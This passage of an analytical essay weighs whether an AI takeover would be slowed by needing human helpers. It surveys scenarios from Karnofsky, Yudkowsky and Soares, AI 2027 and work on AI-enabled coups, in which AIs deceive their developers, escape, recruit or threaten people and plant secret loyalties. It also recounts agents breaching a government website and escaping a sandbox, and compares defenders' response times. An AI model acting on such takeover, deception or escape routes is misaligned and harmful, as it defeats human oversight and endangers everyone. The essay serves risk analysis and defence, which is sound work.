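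Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another. People could still switch off the servers the AIs run on, so the AIs need property where they are safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent servers and buy buildings in their own names, in return for money or a promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs might also threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies.

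In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs' human allies don't have to act by a particular date. The AIs mostly behave well and wait for an opportunity to act together while companies install more of them. He compares them to the supporters of a revolution, who avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. If an ally takes six weeks to find a building, the AIs lose little, because their numbers keep growing. Such delays are therefore weak evidence against this scenario.

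Waiting increases the risk of exposure if the allies know about the plan. Suppose five of them do, and each has a 1 per cent chance per month of telling someone who can act on it. The chance of exposure is then 26 per cent after six months and 70 per cent after two years. But Karnofsky's allies might look like an ordinary trading firm that rents a lot of servers, and a landlord who doesn't know the plan can't reveal it. He also describes AIs that deceive the company running them and use its servers as their headquarters, which requires no allies.

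Threatening a leader is riskier for an AI than renting a building, because a threatened president has advisers, security services and a strong reason to want the AI switched off. No persuasion experiment has tested anything similar, and Karnofsky does not say how often such threats would work.

### Fodor's doubts about factories and followers

James Fodor objects that takeover scenarios treat thinking as the main limit on the speed of research and manufacturing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. New weapons also need testing, specialised equipment and skills that people learn only by doing the work. He therefore expects that even a very capable AI would need years to build a factory for a new kind of weapon.

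How well these examples support his argument depends on how much of the time went to work an AI could speed up. If design and paperwork took ten of the F-35's fifteen years, an AI working 100 times as fast would need about five years and five weeks. If they took only three, it would still need about twelve years. The totals alone do not show which split is closer to the truth. The examples also matter less for a plan that uses existing equipment, and Karnofsky points out that AIs may already be operating drones and other military hardware by then.

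Fodor also doubts that an AI could win enough followers. Leaders such as Napoleon relied on their personal presence and record, which an AI writing messages would lack. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep everyone else loyal. Authorities could freeze its money, and people who work only for pay would then have little reason to stay.

Later experiments have weakened part of this argument by showing that AI systems now persuade people in writing better than expert debaters do. But most of the persuasive effect faded within months, and a takeover might need allies who stay loyal for years and accept serious risks. The point about frozen money still holds, because thinking faster does not let an AI make a bank release an account.

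Several hundred million new workers would be hard to use even if they were all loyal to their employer. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to divide up the work and decide who reports to whom. AI supervisors could do much of that, but they would still need customers to try a product and regulators to approve it.

Rivalry between governments might remove much of the need for recruitment. If the United States and China each feared coming second, they might build guarded AI research sites with their own power supplies and staff them with people who put national interests first. AIs at such a site would already have most of what Karnofsky's headquarters provides. People would have finished the slow work of finding land, building and connecting power before the AIs had any hostile plan, so it would not delay them.

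### Yudkowsky and Soares on unwitting helpers

The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a takeover story in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, obtains money and gets people to work for it. Some of these people do not know they are working for an AI. For much of the story, Sable also depends on the general public, because people still run the power stations and factories that keep it going.

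Sable can work on many projects at once, so a helper who takes a week to answer delays only one of them. The helpers are also easier to replace than the allies who rent the headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario, because most of them need no particular trust in the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one of many possible illustrations, so an objection to a single step does not refute their wider argument that a much cleverer opponent would find some way to win.

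An earlier scenario by Yudkowsky, from 2022, requires even less cooperation. Commercial laboratories fill an order, and one person who doesn't know who the client is carries out a task that leads to a devastating new technology. Most listings on RentAHuman found nobody, but this scenario requires only one person to agree. However, unlike the man walking in circles in Porto, a laboratory worker has a supervisor, safety rules and good reason to ask what a material is for.

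Yudkowsky and Fodor's larger disagreement is about how many experiments the AI would need. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to learn from far less evidence than people need, so its design might work almost at once. Fodor expects a long series of experiments, because nobody has the knowledge the design requires and simulations cannot supply all of it. At three weeks per experiment, a plan with thirty experiments would take about a year and nine months, compared with three weeks for a plan with one. Faster helpers would shorten both plans, but eliminating 29 experiments would save far more time. The data on reply times cannot show how many experiments a superhuman AI would need.

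### AI 2027 and the officials in a hurry

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario depends more on powerful officials than on hired strangers. In it, the leading American AI company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese rival is close behind.

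In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee continues. The AI becomes an adviser to the government and the armed forces, and officials create special economic zones where it can build robot factories with few of the usual rules. The AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other ending, the committee slows down, and the company replaces the suspect system with one that is easier to understand.

*AI 2027* requires a small group to make one decision quickly and many people to then help with construction. Judging by how bank regulators acted in 2023, the scenario's speed is plausible if officials treat China's progress as a deadline, but much less so if they treat it as a matter of ordinary supervision.

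In the scenario, AI designs robots at superhuman speed, but building them is slower because people have to buy and assemble the equipment and factories have to produce the machines. People cooperate because the robots are useful and a rival is building them too, so the AI does not have to recruit them one by one.

The authors have revised their dates more than once. At the end of 2025, their new model put full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had. The delay changes when the scenario might begin, but has little effect on how long a committee takes to decide or a factory takes to convert. A later start could even shorten the human steps if governments used the extra years to install more AI and robots.

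### People as the hands of an AI

Before there are enough robots, an AI could try to get more out of human workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this AI-directed human labour in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought. They expect it to be the first of three stages of very fast growth in physical production. The next would be factories that robots run without people, followed eventually by machines built on an atomic scale.

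In the first stage, workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch what each person does and give them specific advice. It could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, and change a project's schedule as soon as one team fell behind. This stage could spread quickly in principle because it needs better thinking but no new robots. Davidson and Hadshar say that in practice the pace depends on regulation and how well people adapt.

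They estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

- Individual workers might produce about twice as much. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produced 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Better-run organisations might produce about three times as much, since the most productive firms exceed the average by roughly that factor.
- The number of manual workers might double, as people whose office work AI has taken over look for other jobs.

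The product is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten. They are unsure of every factor. The last factor is especially doubtful for the world as a whole, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers and some office workers might prefer to live on benefits.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, objected that their calculation of the first factor assumed workers' output follows a bell curve, in which extremely productive people are very rare. If the real distribution has a fat tail, the best workers may be many times better than average, and an AI that brought everyone up to their level would gain far more. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find a bell curve, except in some elite knowledge work. Manheim answered that most of those studies measure work in which extreme results are impossible.

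If the studies have measured the spread correctly, the shape of the curve has a limited effect on the estimate. In one of the studies, the standard deviation was about 20 per cent of the average. On a bell curve with that spread, the best worker in about 740 produces 1.6 times the average. A log-normal curve with the same spread gives 1.8, and a power law gives 2.5. The estimate would be far too low only if the studies missed much of the spread, as Manheim suspects. It could also be too high, because spoken instructions can give a worker good technique but not strength or years of practice.

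### Why ten times the output is not a tenfold faster plan

Even if the factor of ten is right, it describes throughput, and doubling the number of workers does not shorten any single job. The other two factors can shorten a job by reducing the time workers spend on the task and the time they spend waiting for one another.

Suppose an AI needs 40 days to fill a post, about the average in the American records, and the new employee then needs 30 days to do the work. If better guidance and organisation together make the work six times faster, it takes five days, and the whole plan takes 45 days instead of 70. Hiring still takes 40 days because the candidate has to decide whether to leave her old job, so the plan is only about a third shorter, even though total output may have risen tenfold.

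In the desk errand, a camera would let the AI read the tape measure itself. If the worker measured twice as fast and no longer had to write a report, the errand would take about 85 minutes instead of 95. The AI would also see the scratches and the better desk nearby without another round of messages. But the camera would not shorten the forty minutes before the worker noticed the request, or the time she spent deciding whether it was a scam.

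Constant monitoring may also make people slower to accept a job, though nobody has measured by how much. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that higher productivity might mean people lose some of their freedom. A worker who would happily measure a desk may take longer to agree to wear a camera all day for an AI.

Robots would eventually replace these workers, and an AI would need people only until then. Davidson and Hadshar guess that with current physical technology and plentiful AI thinking, the number of robots might at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years. They expect one to five doublings before robots become easy enough to make that the growth rate doubles.

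An AI that had ten thousand suitable robots and needed ten million would have to wait for the number to double ten times. That would take about two years if growth sped up after every doubling, or about seven and a half years if it sped up only after every five doublings. An AI could seize power sooner if it needed fewer robots or found a faster technology. Over most of this range, though, a plan that depends on a robot workforce still needs human workers for several years.

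### Coups without soldiers

Coups have needed soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. Singh's account explains why officers hesitate until they know what the others will do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for such cooperation. They focus mainly on people who would use AI to seize power, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company.

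They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone. Someone with access to the systems' training could give them a secret loyalty that persists when other institutions start using them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, break into computers and design weapons, while everyone else had much weaker systems.

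If machines under one person's control replaced nine of the ten commanders in the earlier example, nobody would have to guess what those nine would do. Only one human decision would remain, and the machines could act on it at once. The same would be true if an AI with its own aims controlled the machines.

However, an army has to acquire such machines first. Legislators have to fund them, companies have to build them, and officers have to trust them enough to use them. This could take years, so the automation Davidson and colleagues describe moves the slow human steps to before the coup. Most of the people involved would not think they were helping with one. They would agree because machines are cheaper, because they keep soldiers out of danger, or because another country already has them.

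In past coups, an officer could refuse to take part on the night itself by staying in barracks. If machines have replaced him, the last people whose refusal could prevent a coup may be those who approve the purchase or check the software, perhaps five years earlier, when there is no sign of an emergency. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend rules that make military and government AI refuse to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. Each measure works only if people adopt it before the armed forces come to rely on the machines.

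### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the pace of change

How soon armies and offices hand over such work depends on institutions as well as on AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in AI will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, arguing that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

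Kapoor and colleagues criticise two opposite mistakes. One is to expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a view they find among both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. The other is to treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, people who make the first mistake predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and people who make the second reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck but think the next step is to ask whether testing could be faster, for example by doing some of it in computer simulations. Like Amodei, they think at least some of the limits on what intelligence can achieve can be changed.

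Their argument is strongest for changes that need millions of people. A new way of treating patients has to reach many hospitals, each with its own managers, budget and habits, whereas a takeover plan might need only one hospital, or none. If 95 per cent of organisations refuse to give an AI access to their systems, AI will spread through the economy much more slowly, but this may not slow an AI that needs access to any one of a hundred organisations. Slow average adoption therefore protects society better against scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which needs whole industries and armies to change, than against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI needs a single unwitting helper.

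Faster institutions also help anyone who uses them. If a regulator approves good drugs in months instead of years, a harmful application may also get through faster unless the regulator's checks improve too. Kapoor and colleagues want reform together with a broad set of defences, of which they consider resilience the most neglected. A society that can withstand and recover from an attack depends less on noticing it in time.

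### Defenders wait for people too

The safety gained from slow human helpers depends partly on how quickly other people respond. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from documents that the government gave to parliament.

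| Stage of the response | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
| Until OpenAI e-mailed the agency responsible | 29 days |
| Until the agency noticed the e-mail | 35 h 30 min |
| Until the agency's staff confirmed the weakness | 4 days |
| Until the prime minister's office learned of it | 4 days |

The sequence took about three months. OpenAI found the breach while looking back through billions of test and training runs, and 83 of the roughly 92 days passed before it told anyone in the government. It then wrote to an address for public tips, which the agency's security team checked once a day. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). According to Information Age, OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients'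 records or kept its access, so the delay did less damage than it might have.

The agent needed no human help to break in. Human pace slowed only the defenders, because detecting the agent and responding officially had to go through at least two organisations.

OpenAI reacted much faster when an agent reached the internet from a closed training environment on 20 September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An AI with a speed multiplier of 100 could do more than ten days of human thinking in that time.

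OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that automates part of this response. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job, and also if the system itself fails. If somebody had given such an order when they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have had less than 16 minutes after its first query instead of more than two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start only after someone decides, so a manager who spends an hour consulting colleagues delays the halt by an hour. The system also covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it could not stop a copy on servers rented by the allies in Karnofsky's scenario, or recall a person who had already set out on an errand.

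Whether slowness protects anyone therefore depends on when the defenders first notice a sign of the plan. If the plan takes T days, a visible sign appears after v days and the response takes r days, the defenders succeed only if v + r is less than T. The ten-round plan took 10.2 days with a fast AI. If a helper reports it after one day and the response takes nine days, which is how long OpenAI's e-mail took to reach the prime minister's office, the defenders have a few hours to spare. If the helper reports it after two days, they are too late. Doubling the plan's length would help them in both cases, but not if the first sign anyone notices is the final step.

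| Scenario | Slow human steps | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Allies acquire servers and property | What looks like an ordinary company |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Helpers carry out separate tasks | Small parts of the plan |
| *AI 2027* | Officials and factories adopt AI | Nearly everything except the AI's aims |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Governments automate armies and offices | The purchases, but perhaps not whom the machines obey |

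In the first two scenarios, the defenders' problem is noticing that anything is happening. In the last two, the slow steps happen in public, but people still may not object, because the steps look like progress. Delay helps in those two scenarios only if someone uses the time to check what the systems would do with the power they are gaining.

Defenders can openly ask a hundred experts for help and act on the first good answer, while a hostile AI increases its risk of exposure with each extra person it approaches. Defenders can also decide beforehand who may give an order, as the 1991 banking law did, so that the person on duty can stop a model without waiting for a meeting. But false alarms would also stop jobs. If monitors raise twenty alerts a day and only one a month is serious, stopping a job at every alert interrupts about six hundred jobs to catch one dangerous one. A company that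 finds this too expensive will have a person check each alert first, so the speed of the response will again depend on how quickly that person reads and decides.
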